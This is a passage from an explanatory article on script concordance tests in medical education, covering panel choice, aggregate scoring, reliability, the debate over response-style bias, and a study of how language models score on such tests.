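The format deliberately leaves out two parts of clinical reasoning, thinking of hypotheses and gathering information. The examinee receives a hypothesis and a finding, and only has to judge how well they fit. A doctor who would never have thought of Ménière's disease, or never have asked how long the episodes lasted, can still earn full marks. Lubarsky and colleagues accept that it is "in a sense, misleading" to say that the test evaluates clinical reasoning, because it covers only this one step. Like multiple-choice exams, the format is open to the objection that it supplies both the possible answers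 and the relevant findings, but it does address the objection that those exams need a single correct answer.

### Choosing the panel

Fournier and colleagues recommend a panel of 10 to 20 members, with at least 15 for a high-stakes exam. They cite research by Gagnon, who found that reliability improved only slightly beyond 20 members and that panels smaller than 10 gave less dependable estimates. Panel members take the test alone, under the same conditions as the examinees and without preparing for it. The examiners keep the panel's answers anonymous.

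It is less clear who should be on the panel. Members are supposed to represent the profession that the examinees hope to join, so Fournier and colleagues prefer clinicians with broad experience to narrow specialists. But they leave open whether family doctors or gynaecologists should set the key for a test of family doctors' knowledge of gynaecology. Lubarsky and colleagues add that there is no agreed definition of an expert, and suggest identifying experts by certification, years of practice or reputation.

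The choice of panel affects scores. Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, scored the same answers from 935 French students against several panels. The median score was 69.1 with a panel of 20 residents (doctors in specialist training), 67.1 with 20 less experienced physicians and 65.4 with 20 experienced ones. The researchers considered these differences small. For individual students, however, the effect of switching from residents to experienced physicians typically ranged from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 4, which could matter to someone near the pass mark.

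After the panel has answered, the examiners discard some questions. If all the members choose the same point, the question works like an ordinary multiple-choice question. If their answers are scattered evenly over the scale, the question is probably ambiguous. Lubarsky and colleagues want answers that cluster around one point, with some spread.

Charlin, Gagnon and colleagues (2006), in *Assessment of clinical reasoning in the context of uncertainty*, tested whether disagreement on the panel helps to distinguish levels of experience. They gave 102 questions in family medicine to 157 students, 30 residents and 30 practising doctors. The scores of the most and least experienced groups differed by 1.5 standard deviations on the questions where the panel's answers varied most, and by 0.31 on those where they varied least, a difference that could have been due to chance. Exam committees that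 drop multiple-choice questions because their experts disagree may be dropping some of their most informative ones. The result doesn't show how much disagreement is too much, and Fournier and colleagues still treat questions with very wide disagreement as noise.

### Turning the panel's answers into marks

Most script concordance tests use aggregate scoring:

credit for an answer = panel members who chose it / panel members who chose the most popular answer

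In an example from Fournier and colleagues, 15 panel members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. In an example from Lubarsky and colleagues, eight choose +1, five choose +2 and two choose 0.

| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 members, nearly agreed | 15 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit | 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 members, divided | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 |

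An examinee's total is the sum of the credits divided by the number of questions, times 100. The panel's most popular answer always earns a full mark, however narrowly it won. Partial credit is given because a minority of experienced clinicians may have a defensible reading of the case, though critics dispute whether popularity on a panel is a good measure of defensibility. Lubarsky and colleagues made up the second set of figures, which they use for the question about 30-minute vertigo, and a real panel would probably lean the other way.

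An examinee scores 100 only by choosing the panel's most common answer to every question, and panel members themselves do not do that. The 18 members in the first example would average 0.85 on the question, and the 15 in the second would average 0.78. Average panel scores of around 80 are therefore normal, and a score of 80 does not mean that 80% of the answers were correct.

Even that figure depends on whether panel members are scored against a key that includes their own answers. If it does, they get some credit for agreeing with themselves. Deschênes, Dionne and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of the Aggregate Scoring Method in a Judgment Concordance Test*, measured the effect on a closely related exam of professional behaviour, with 14 panel members and 32 questions. The members averaged 81.9 with their own answers in the key and 76.2 without them. Studies do not always report which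 method they used.

Examiners may base the pass mark on the panel's scores. In the Adelaide exam the panel averaged 79.3 with a standard deviation of 5.7, and Duggan and Charlin set the pass mark four standard deviations lower, at 56. Four of the 132 students failed. Leaving each panel member's own answers out of the key used to score them would probably have lowered the pass mark.

### Scores and experience

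The most common evidence for the format is that scores rise with training, as script theory predicts. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues gave 90 questions on lung, urological and breast cancer to 155 people in Quebec (*The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, 2009). They dropped 20 questions that did not separate high scorers from low scorers. On the remaining 70, students averaged 51.6, residents 71.2 and specialists 76.7.

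The 20-point gap between students and residents is large, but it isn't specific evidence that the residents' knowledge was better organised, because the students would also have done worse on a test of plain facts. They had just attended a lecture on radiation oncology, and only four had any clinical experience of it.

The gap between residents and specialists is only 5.5 points, and the design favoured the specialists. They formed the panel, so answers earned credit for matching theirs. Each specialist was also scored against a key that included their own answers, which would raise their scores by about one point if other questions resembled the one Lambert and colleagues use to illustrate their scoring. The researchers had also removed three specialists with unusually low scores. Comparing junior and senior residents avoids these problems, since no resident was on the panel. Residents in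 their first three years averaged 68.9, and those in their last two years averaged 76.5. There were only 11 senior residents, but this is the study's most convincing evidence that agreement with specialists grows with training.

Gaps between general practitioners and students are smaller. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2019) gave 40 questions to three groups in Australia and scored their answers against those of a separate panel of 17 specialists.

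| Group | Number | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Final-year medical students | 105 | 64.9 |
| Junior doctors training in general practice | 19 | 68.4 |
| Experienced general practitioners | 13 | 70.4 |
| Specialist panel | 17 | 79.4 |

Only the difference between the students and the experienced general practitioners was statistically significant. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student would outscore a randomly chosen general practitioner about one time in four. The general practitioners' scores were closer to the students' than to the panel's, perhaps because many of the questions came from hospital specialties. The comparison may understate the value of experience, because the students had practised the format and were sitting an exam that counted, while the doctors were volunteers.

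Preparation can affect scores more than an extra year of training. In Adelaide, 23 sixth-year volunteers averaged 63.6 on the exam, and the fifth-year students, who took it about a month later, averaged 68.6. Duggan and Charlin attribute the difference to the fifth-years' preparation, because nothing depended on the result for the volunteers. Wan and colleagues compared five cohorts of students in their third and fourth years, when both exams counted, and found that the average rose from 64.0 to 68.9, about half a standard deviation.

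In *Reliability and validity of the script concordance test for postgraduate students*, Subra, Chicoulaa and colleagues (2017) gave 90 French trainees in general practice the same 135 questions seven times over three years. The trainees' average was 71.1 at the start and 73.1 at the end, compared with 76.7 for the panel of academic general practitioners. This two-point gain was smaller than the uncertainty in one trainee's score, which was more than five points either way. The test could therefore detect progress in the group, but not reliably in a particular trainee. The average fell by almost four points when the trainees took the test online instead of on paper in a classroom.

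Peyrony and colleagues tested students with 30 questions on cardiology and emergency medicine. Students who had done placements in those departments scored no higher than those who had not. The researchers suggest that the questions were too general for specialised experience to help.

### Reliability in practice

Lambert and colleagues report an alpha of 0.90 for their 70 questions, which would be excellent for an hour's exam. They used the same answers to choose which questions to keep and to calculate alpha, which tends to inflate alpha. Their examinees also ranged from near-beginners to specialists, and alpha rises with the spread of ability. If 0.90 applies to the three groups together and measurement error was the same for everyone, reliability among the residents alone would be about 0.78.

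Alpha is lower in exams for a single class. In Adelaide, 158 questions taken by the fifth-year students gave an alpha of 0.62, which rose to 0.76 after Duggan and Charlin removed 40 questions on which stronger students tended to do worse. Good questions also take a lot of work to produce. The Adelaide staff wrote 832, judged 436 suitable for students and used 158. Lubarsky and colleagues warn that discarding questions to raise alpha may leave parts of the subject uncovered, so they advise writing 50% more questions than the final test needs.

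Short script concordance tests perform poorly. For *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* (2017), Nseir, Elkalioubie and colleagues added nine script concordance questions to each of two exams, in cardiology and gynaecology, which about 520 students took at the University of Lille. The questions had low reliability, with an alpha of 0.31. In cardiology, 91% of both the students who passed the rest of the exam and those who failed it scored at least half marks on these questions. Nseir and colleagues concluded that schools should not use the format in exams that count towards a fourth-year student's grade.

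Their data don't quite support such a general conclusion. The students knew that their answers would not affect their grades. Also, if all 18 questions are equally variable and equally correlated, the alpha formula from the previous section predicts a reliability of only about 0.65 for 75 questions of the same quality. By the same calculation, the alphas of 0.43 to 0.53 that Peyrony and colleagues found for 30 questions would rise to between 0.65 and 0.74 for 75 questions. These projections are lower than the 0.75 to 0.80 that Lubarsky and colleagues give for a test of that length, and critics question whether alpha suits the format at all.

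### The reasoning behind the answers

An examinee can match the panel by guessing or for a bad reason. Wan, Tor and Hudson measured how often this happens in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (2020) by asking students to write down their reasoning before choosing each answer. Across three practice tests with 38 questions in total, 209 students gave about 2,700 answers. Wan then compared the students' explanations with the panel's reasoning.

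| Credit earned | Answers | Explanation consistent with the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,679 | 1,673 sound |
| Partial | 700 | 696 sound |
| None | 315 | 312 faulty |

Agreement of 99% is higher than one would expect from almost any exam, and several features of the study could have inflated it. One researcher coded all the explanations, and the paper does not report a second coder or any attempt to hide the students' answers from him. The team had already revised or removed questions on which the panel gave inconsistent answers, and those are the questions most likely to divide people who reason well. Students may also think more carefully when they have to write a reason first than they would in a timed exam.

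One of the team's own examples suggests that the study undercounts unfairly marked answers. A 45-year-old man has had upper abdominal pain for three days, and antacids relieve it. Most of the panel thought this made endoscopy, an examination of the stomach with a camera, much less appropriate. Wan and colleagues write that "a significant number" of students assumed the pain kept coming back, and so thought endoscopy was more appropriate. Their reasoning was sensible, since the vignette hadn't ruled out that assumption, and they got no credit. Yet the study counts only three answers in total as sound reasoning that got no credit because no panel member had chosen the same answer. The team later rewrote the vignette to say that the man had never had such pain before.

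Wan and colleagues also cite an earlier study of paediatric trainees by Power and colleagues, who found faulty reasoning behind some credited answers and sound reasoning behind some poor ones. A cautious reading of the 2020 study is that on straightforward, carefully edited questions, students who agree with the panel usually do so for the right reasons.

### Relations to other exams

If script concordance tests measure something beyond factual knowledge, their scores should correlate with those of other exams, but not too closely. In Adelaide the correlation was 0.5 with the multiple-choice exam and 0.41 with the OSCE. Measurement error lowers such correlations. Because the script concordance test had a reliability of 0.62, it could not have correlated at more than about 0.79 even with a perfect measure of the same ability. The two written exams therefore overlapped considerably, though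 measurement error probably doesn't explain all of the difference between them.

There is less evidence that the scores predict later performance. Brailovsky, Charlin and colleagues (2001), in *Measurement of clinical reflective capacity early in training*, followed 24 medical students in Quebec from the end of their hospital placements to the end of their family medicine training two years later. Their script concordance scores correlated at 0.45 with each of two later exams, one with short written answers about managing patients and the other an oral exam that simulated office visits. The correlation with an OSCE was 0.34 and not statistically significant. The researchers had expected this correlation to be weaker because an OSCE also tests hands-on skills.

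A correlation of 0.45 means the early scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the later ones. With only 24 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72, so the study cannot show that the test predicts written and oral exams better than it predicts an OSCE. The later measures were also exams, so they don't show whether high scorers go on to diagnose and treat patients better.

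## The dispute over scoring against a divided panel

Under aggregate scoring, an answer earns credit according to how many panel members chose it. By 2013, recent reviews had judged script concordance tests reliable and valid, and perhaps nearly ready for high-stakes exams. But in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) concluded that nobody should recommend aggregate scoring. They argued that its scoring keys are illogical, that the published reliability figures leave out important sources of error, and that answers near the middle of the scale earn more credit than answers at the ends, whatever the examinee knows.

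The format's developers had defended aggregate scoring with evidence like that in the previous section. According to Deschênes and colleagues, reviews from 2011 and 2012 supported it because the tests were internally consistent, scores rose with experience, and no other method had done clearly better. After the critique appeared, Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin (2013) published a commentary, *Scoring the Script Concordance Test*, subtitled "not a black and white issue". The critics maintained their position in a 2014 letter, whose title includes the phrase "strong inferences about examinees require stronger evidence".

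### Opposite answers that both earn credit

Bland and colleagues criticized the scoring keys as early as 2005. Deschênes and colleagues give an example in which every panel member marks +1. An examinee who marks +2 gets no credit, and neither does one who marks −2, although +2 only overstates the finding's effect and −2 gets its direction wrong.

When a panel splits, the scoring key can give high credit to opposite answers. In an invented example, one of 15 members marks −2, seven mark −1 (less likely), one marks 0 and six mark +1 (more likely). An answer of −1 earns full credit and +1 earns 0.86, while 0 earns only 0.14. The same finding cannot make a diagnosis both less likely and more likely in the same patient, so either about half the panel is wrong or the two groups imagined different patients.

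Exam writers can avoid such keys by screening out the questions that produce them. *Improving the validity of Script Concordance Testing by optimising and balancing items* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2018) describes this practice at the researchers' own Australian medical school. Examiners there discard or rewrite a question if the panel's answers split into two camps, spread evenly over the scale or include an isolated outlier. This affects 20 to 30% of the questions each year. Each remaining question has one clear favourite answer, with partial credit for its neighbours.

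This answers the objection, but it makes the exam more like the multiple-choice tests it was meant to improve on. Charlin and colleagues had found that the questions with the most varied panel answers best distinguished students from doctors. The two positions are compatible if the useful variation is a spread around one answer rather than a split between opposite ones. Where examiners do not screen for splits, the objection still applies.

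### Errors that alpha misses

The second objection concerns reliability. Lineberry and colleagues reviewed the published studies and found that most reported only Cronbach's alpha. The studies generally did not examine whether a different panel would have produced a different key, whether individual panel members answer reliably, or whether examinees would score the same on another day.

Peyrony and colleagues had shown how much a student's score can depend on the choice of panel, and panel members also change their minds. In *Experts' responses in script concordance tests*, Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019) asked ten Argentine gastroenterologists who had served on a panel to answer 15 of its cases again nine months later. Their agreement with their earlier answers was 0.33 (weighted kappa), where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Although they said they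 were confident in their answers, they switched in 30 of 150 instances after reading their colleagues' reasoning.

Ten doctors and 15 cases are a small sample, and the questions were about what to do, which depends more on local resources than diagnosis does. Individual inconsistency also matters less than it seems, because errors partly cancel out across a panel. But a scoring key based on ten such doctors would probably change if they answered again, and alpha does not measure that.

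More recently, Perdrix, Pinsault and Dionne looked for errors in the scoring key itself. In *Script concordance test issues, the trail of expert calibration* (2026), they asked 16 experienced physiotherapists to justify each of their answers to 21 vignettes. The justification did not clearly support the answer in 37 of 336 cases, though 20 of those justifications were too incomplete to judge. A statistical screen for unexpected answers flagged 11, but only three were among the 37, and it missed the six clearest contradictions. Two researchers also judged that one physiotherapist had answered five vignettes wrongly. Ordinary aggregate scoring would have given some credit to an examinee who made the same mistakes.

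Experts can also agree on judgements that differ from the published evidence. Nseir and colleagues cite a study that compared emergency consultants' judgements with likelihood ratios from the literature and raised doubts about using such a panel as the standard. None of the changes to item selection or scoring described below deals with these errors, so the reliability objection still stands. Answering it would require studies that vary the panel and the testing occasion as well as the questions.

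### Why the middle of the scale earns more

The objection that drew the most attention concerns response style. According to Lineberry and colleagues, answers at the ends of the scale earn less credit because of the rules for choosing questions, together with a statistical artefact of the format.

Examiners discard questions on which the whole panel agrees. Panels probably agree most readily when a finding is nearly decisive, which puts the answer at −2 or +2. On the remaining questions, panel members who disagree with a colleague's +2 can only choose a lower score. The midpoint has neighbours on both sides, so it earns partial credit whether a question leans up or down.

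An invented four-question test illustrates the effect. Fifteen panel members answered each question, and the credit for each point is in brackets.

| Question | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (0) | 1 (0.13) | 4 (0.50) | 8 (1) | 2 (0.25) |
| B | 2 (0.25) | 8 (1) | 4 (0.50) | 1 (0.13) | 0 (0) |
| C | 0 (0) | 3 (0.33) | 9 (1) | 3 (0.33) | 0 (0) |
| D | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 3 (0.43) | 7 (1) | 5 (0.71) |
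| Average credit | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

An examinee who marks 0 on every item, in effect judging that no finding matters, scores 61%, even though most of the panel disagrees with her on A, B and D. Another examinee sees which way every finding points but marks +2 on A and D, −2 on B and 0 on C, and scores 55%. With the same medical knowledge, he would have scored 100% if he had marked +1 and −1 instead of +2 and −2.

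In this example, marking +1 throughout also earns 61%, because two of the three findings that matter point upwards. Adding more questions that lean downwards would remove that advantage, but not the advantage of marking 0.

The effect was even larger in the real 40-question test that Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed. Wan and colleagues report that examinees averaged 49.5%, and that changing every −2 to −1 and every +2 to +1 raised the average to 69.2%. Marking 0 throughout would have earned 57.6%, more than most examinees got by using the scale as intended.

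That test had a panel of only eight, below the minimum of ten recommended in guides to the format, and its average score was unusually low. A later simulation used three tests with at least 15 panel members each. Answering 0 to every question gave a score between 0.7 and 2.2 standard deviations below the average examinee's. On the test where this strategy did best, it would still beat about a quarter of examinees if scores follow a bell curve. The 2013 figures therefore overstate how well the strategy works on a well-made test, but the flaw also affects tests with larger panels.

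No examinee is likely to mark 0 forty times. *The script concordance test* (Custers, 2018), a commentary on the later simulation, describes a more plausible tactic of answering the questions one is sure of and marking 0 on the rest. On the invented test, someone who knew only that the finding in D supports the hypothesis could score 75% by marking +1 there and 0 elsewhere.

Test-takers can easily fall into the habit of avoiding the ends of the answer scale. *The script concordance test for clinical reasoning* (See, Tan and Lim, 2014) tested 26 doctors training in lung and critical care medicine, using a panel of 16. Avoiding extreme answers would have raised the scores of the ten lowest scorers by at least one standard deviation on both sets of questions. The cut-offs that best separated fellows from the residents below them and the senior physicians above them were only 1.15 standard deviations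 apart. Avoiding extreme answers could therefore move a resident across most of the range that was supposed to mark a fellow's level of skill.

### Balancing the questions

See and colleagues found that the problem disappeared in hypothetical tests where the panel's most common answer lay at an end of the scale on half the questions. Wan and colleagues had been building real exams this way since 2013, and they compared eight of them with the two from 2012. Each had 40 questions and about 120 examinees.

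| | Two exams before balancing | Eight exams after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the favourite answer at an end | 13 and 15 | 18 to 22 |
| Average score of the class | 60.5 and 65.2 | 62.0 to 73.5 |
| Score for marking 0 throughout | 38.8 and 51.3 | 13.7 to 35.0 |
| Change if the weakest tenth had avoided the ends | +5.4 and −1.1 | −0.9 to −13.6 |

Before balancing, a student who marked 0 throughout could have passed one of the 2012 exams. After balancing, that strategy would have failed every time. The evidence comes from one school, with only two exams for comparison, but the arithmetic would work the same way anywhere, since marking 0 throughout scores well only if the panel often favours 0 or a point next to it.

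The exam on which marking 0 throughout earned only 13.7% had just two questions where 0 was the panel's most common answer. Recognising that a finding is irrelevant is part of interpreting it, so solving the problem this way makes the exam a less complete test of interpretation.

Response style also still affects scores after balancing, but a different style loses marks. In seven of the eight balanced exams, changing the weakest students' extreme answers to milder ones lowered their scores significantly, by up to 13.6 points. A cautious student who sees which way each finding points, but marks +1 where the panel prefers +2, now does worse than a bolder student with the same knowledge. That would be fair only if the choice between +1 and +2 reflected medical judgment rather than temperament.

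Wan (2020), in *Exploring the Validity of Script Concordance Testing to Assess the Clinical Reasoning*, found that the lowest-scoring quarter of students in five classes avoided the extreme answers. Wan calls this deliberate, though the answers alone cannot show intention. The weak students may have been uncertain, or they may have ranked low partly because they were cautious. A language model could also tend to avoid extreme answers.

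### Other ways to turn answers into marks

Another response is to keep the questions and change the scoring. Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, compared aggregate scoring with several alternatives. Single-best-answer scoring gives a mark for the panel's favourite answer and nothing for any other. Distance scoring takes marks off for each step away from the panel's answer:

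credit = 1 − (steps between the examinee's answer and the panel's) / 4

The panel's answer can be either its most popular choice or its average. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review covering Germany, Austria and Switzerland, reports that the critics suggested a scale with only three points. On that scale, a finding counts against the hypothesis, makes no difference or supports it.

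Applied to the invented test, these rules treat the two examinees very differently.

| Scoring rule | Marks 0 throughout | Right direction, always extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate, five points | 61% | 55% |
| Distance from the most popular answer | 81% | 81% |
| Distance from the average answer | 84% | 79% |
| Single best answer, five points | 25% | 25% |
| Aggregate, three points | 51% | 100% |
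| Single best answer, three points | 25% | 100% |

The examinee who understood the findings scores higher only on the three-point scale. Distance scoring favors the midpoint because 0 is never more than two steps from any answer. It can also favor an unpopular answer when the panel splits. In the earlier example with seven members at −1 and six at +1, the panel's average is −0.2, so the closest answer is 0, which only one member chose.

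A three-point scale removes the choice between strong and mild answers, which eliminates most of the effect of response style. But panelists can still disagree, examinees can still gain by marking 0 when they are unsure, and the exam no longer tests whether an examinee can tell a decisive finding from a suggestive one.

Studies of real exams have compared these rules mainly by alpha. Goos and colleagues gave 52 questions on acute abdominal pain to 56 students and used a panel of 16 surgeons. Alpha was 0.75 for aggregate scoring, 0.77 and 0.79 for the two distance rules, and 0.68 for single best answer. A thesis, *A Psychometric Evaluation of Script Concordance Tests for Measuring Clinical Reasoning*, applied six scoring methods to 522 results from a problem-solving test and 1,040 from an emergency medicine test. All six methods distinguished levels of training, but the three-point methods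 were less reliable.

Defenders can fairly conclude that aggregate scoring does no worse than its rivals by these measures, but the measures can't settle the dispute. An examinee who always avoids the ends of the scale gains a little on question after question, which raises alpha. Part of the higher reliability of five-point scoring could therefore come from examinees' stable habits in using the scale. Distinguishing students from experienced doctors is also weak evidence for a scoring method, since almost any medical test would do it.

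The thesis also tested whether the questions measure a single ability, an assumption behind adding up the marks. It used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain why people do well on some questions and badly on others. The results did not support the assumption. Under every scoring method tested, the common factors were only weakly related to the answers and explained little of the variation.

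A low correlation with tests of knowledge is similarly ambiguous. Goos and colleagues found almost no relation between their students' script concordance scores and their multiple-choice results, and concluded that the script concordance test measured something independent of factual knowledge. See and colleagues also found a poor correlation, among 14 fellows. The scores might reflect clinical reasoning, but they might also reflect response style, which is independent of factual knowledge.

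### A change in belief or the belief that results

Another objection predates the 2013 critique and applies to any scoring rule. In *The response process validity of a script concordance test item*, Kreiter (2012) questioned whether firm evidence showed that examinees interpret clinical data as the test assumes when they choose an answer. For example, they could be reporting either how far the finding changes their belief in the hypothesis or how strongly they believe it afterwards.

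In a question from Goos and colleagues, a 25-year-old woman has excruciating pain in the lower right of her abdomen and feels sick. The hypothesis is appendicitis, and the new finding is that she vomits. An examinee who already thought appendicitis very likely might feel that vomiting adds little. That examinee would mark 0 or +1 to report how much the finding changed her belief, but +2 to report how likely she now thinks appendicitis is. The printed labels mix the two, with "more likely" for +1 and "very likely" for +2.

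In *Script concordance test item response process*, Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin (2012) replied to Kreiter by distinguishing judgements of probability from judgements of typicality, meaning how well a finding fits the usual picture of a disease. In the earlier vertigo case, for example, high blood pressure is typical of transient ischemic attacks but only weak evidence for them. According to Wan and colleagues, the reply suggested asking examinees to think aloud to find out which kind of judgement they make.

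For *The cognitive process of test takers when using the script concordance test rating scale* (2020), Gawad, Wood and colleagues interviewed ten residents and five staff surgeons who had taken a surgical test. The participants disagreed about what 0 meant, when to mark 1 and when to mark 2, and which mark showed agreement with the proposed treatment. Some wanted to carry out the treatment and add another procedure, and it was unclear which mark they should choose.

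These results and the 2020 study by Wan and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to conflict. In that study, students' written reasoning almost always justified the credit they earned. A student may reason soundly that a finding supports a diagnosis and still have no medical basis for marking +1 instead of +2. Neighbouring answers usually earn partial credit, so Wan and colleagues would count either choice as sound.

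The Argentine gastroenterologists provide the clearest evidence that people start from different beliefs. In 133 instances, groups of them agreed about how a new finding affected a proposed action, but in 118 of these they had disagreed beforehand about how suitable the action was. In 30 of 150 instances, an expert would not ordinarily have considered the action, and in 54 an expert would have gathered more information first.

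Better labels would remove part of the ambiguity. The answer scale in the exams that Wan and colleagues studied runs from "much less likely" to "much more likely", so its points describe changes in likelihood, with 0 meaning no change. But two clinicians who agree about the strength of a finding can still report different changes if they start from different probabilities. Kreiter's objection applies even with balanced questions, careful panels and any scoring rule in the table, unless the vignette states a starting probability or the question asks directly about the strength of the evidence.

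## How language models do on script concordance tests

In 2025 Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues gave script concordance questions to ten language models and published the results in NEJM AI as *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*. The models did about as well as medical students but worse than experienced doctors, and McCoy and colleagues concluded that the models were overconfident. The dispute over aggregate scoring matters to that conclusion because this scoring tends to reduce credit for strong answers regardless of what the examinee knows.

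### 750 questions from ten exams

The benchmark, called concor.dance, contains 750 questions from ten datasets. According to the study's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the datasets came from several institutions and specialties around the world, and nine had not been released before. Models tested in early 2025 are therefore unlikely to have been trained on most of the questions, a clear advantage over MedQA.

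Across all the datasets, the human comparison group consists of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, who are senior doctors who have completed their training. On each exam, the models are compared only with the people who took it.

The preprint has test results for four models. *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, gives the journal article's scores for five models, two of which were also in the preprint.

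| Model | Reasoning model | Preprint | Journal article |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | yes | | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | no | 63.6 | 63.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58.8 | |
| o1-preview | yes | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | | 55.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | 54.4 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | yes | | 52.1 |

The scores of the two models in both versions changed by only 0.3 points, so the columns are roughly comparable. Each score has a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points, which probably measures how much the average would vary with a different selection of questions. If credit on single questions has a standard deviation of about 0.35, the standard deviation of the average over 750 questions is 0.35 / √750, or about 1.3 points.

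The models ranked in an unusual order. According to the preprint, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, although it does better on other medical benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview was no better than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Yet o3, also a reasoning model, scored highest, so training models to reason at length did not lower every model's score.

### What a score of 67.8 means

Under aggregate scoring, o3's 67.8 is its average credit per question, expressed as a percentage, not the percentage of questions it answered correctly. o3 could have earned the same score by choosing the panel's most popular answer on about two-thirds of the questions and getting no credit on the rest, or by choosing it on 45% of them and averaging about 0.41 credit on the others.

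The preprint compares the models' script concordance scores with their much higher scores on multiple-choice benchmarks. This comparison exaggerates the models' weakness, because panel members typically average only about 80 on a script concordance test. Comparing the models with people on each format is more informative. The leading models outscore human experts on MedQA. On the script concordance questions, models matched or exceeded students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

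Even that comparison depends on the exam. A score of 67.8 would be close to a typical resident's on the radiation oncology test by Lambert and colleagues, but halfway between those of final-year students and experienced general practitioners on the Australian test.

The doctors may also have had an advantage that has little to do with reasoning. If a hospital's panel consists of its own senior staff, the residents they trained will share their habits about which tests to order and which treatments to prefer. A model has to match ten panels from different places, with no way of knowing the local habits. Any attending physicians who also sat on the panels would have had a further advantage, because their own answers were part of the scoring key.

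### Overconfidence or a habit with the scale

PcMED Project also quotes McCoy and colleagues describing models "disproportionately favoring extreme belief shifts" and failing to recognise when a finding should leave a hypothesis unchanged, which means the models marked −2 and +2 too often and 0 too seldom. It adds that models tuned for reasoning overused strong answers, and suggests that such training might make a model less flexible when a case is uncertain. McCoy says in ICT&health's news report *Study* that the models overrate trivial details and that some tuning meant to make them more helpful has made their overconfidence worse.

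AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that models often do worse than senior residents because of overconfidence. Pittman, in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*, attributes the gap to judgement rather than factual knowledge. Response style is another possible cause, because a model can interpret every finding correctly and still lose credit by marking +2 where the panel prefers +1.

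A modest tendency to choose extreme ratings could account for the whole gap. Suppose the attending physicians averaged 80 and o3 lost 0.7 of a mark each time it chose +2 when the panel chose +1, or −2 when the panel chose −1. Doing this on about one question in six would put o3 12 points behind them, even if it always judged the direction of a finding correctly.

Researchers could measure the effect of response style without collecting any new answers. They could calculate the score for marking 0 on all 750 questions, a strategy that earned from 13.7 to 57.6 on the exams in the previous section. A score at the top of that range would be higher than those of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, so their results are hard to interpret without this baseline. Researchers could also change every −2 to −1 and every +2 to +1 in the models' answers and score them again, or merge the scale into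 three points for models, people and panels so that only the direction of the answer counts. These checks would need to include the residents and attending physicians, who also have habits in how they use the scale. The preprint's abstract and PcMED Project's summary mention none of these checks.

Giving too few zeros is a more serious fault than giving too many strong answers. On a three-point scale, +1 and +2 count as the same answer. But a model that takes a recently removed skin lesion as evidence for Ménière's disease has treated an irrelevant fact as relevant, which is wrong on any scale. One possible reason is that exam writers seldom include a detail without a purpose, so a model trained on many exam questions may treat every detail as a clue. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would fit McCoy's remark about trivial details.

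A model that gives more strong answers than the panel may be overestimating the evidence, or it may only be using the labels differently. In the earlier example, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 5 raised a probability of 20% to about 56%. No medical fact determines whether that rise counts as "more likely" or "much more likely". Researchers could avoid the labels by asking for a probability before and after each finding. A model that moves from 20% to 95% has treated the finding as if its likelihood ratio were 76, so it is overconfident about the evidence. A model that moves to 56% and then marks +2 has weighed the evidence correctly but uses the label more freely than the panel does.

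The order of the answers on the scale might also matter. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) shuffled the answer options on multiple-choice tests in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. On M-ARC, the test of inflexible reasoning, the best and worst scores of xAI's Grok 4 differed by 11 points across shuffled versions but by only 2 when the order stayed the same. On a script concordance test, the strongest answers always come first and last, so a model that prefers certain positions in a list could seem to prefer certain strengths of evidence. Running the questions again with the scale reversed would detect a preference for one end.

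*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) provides separate evidence that models handle degrees of certainty crudely. Its dataset contains 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 expressions of uncertainty, such as "possible pneumonia", sorted into five levels. The study tested whether three models preserved these expressions when working on the text. The models often kept the original wording less than half the time and had particular trouble with neighbouring levels. This result does not depend on a panel or on aggregate scoring. However, preserving someone else's degree of certainty is a different task from judging a finding, and errors between neighbouring levels can go in either direction, so the study is better evidence of crudeness than of overconfidence.

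The cause of the extreme answers also matters for medical schools that may want to replace expert panels with models. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes a 32-question test on heart and lung medicine that ChatGPT-4o wrote for 25 second-year students. Six language models served as the expert panel and generated the scoring keys. If models overuse the ends of the scale, the keys they generate would give students credit for doing the same.

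### Updating a diagnosis step by step

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adapted the format to real emergency patients. Its 2026 version contains 25,174 clinical notes from 3,437 patients at a large academic hospital. Emergency physicians used these records to write 194 cases, each with a one-line summary and three to five possible diagnoses.

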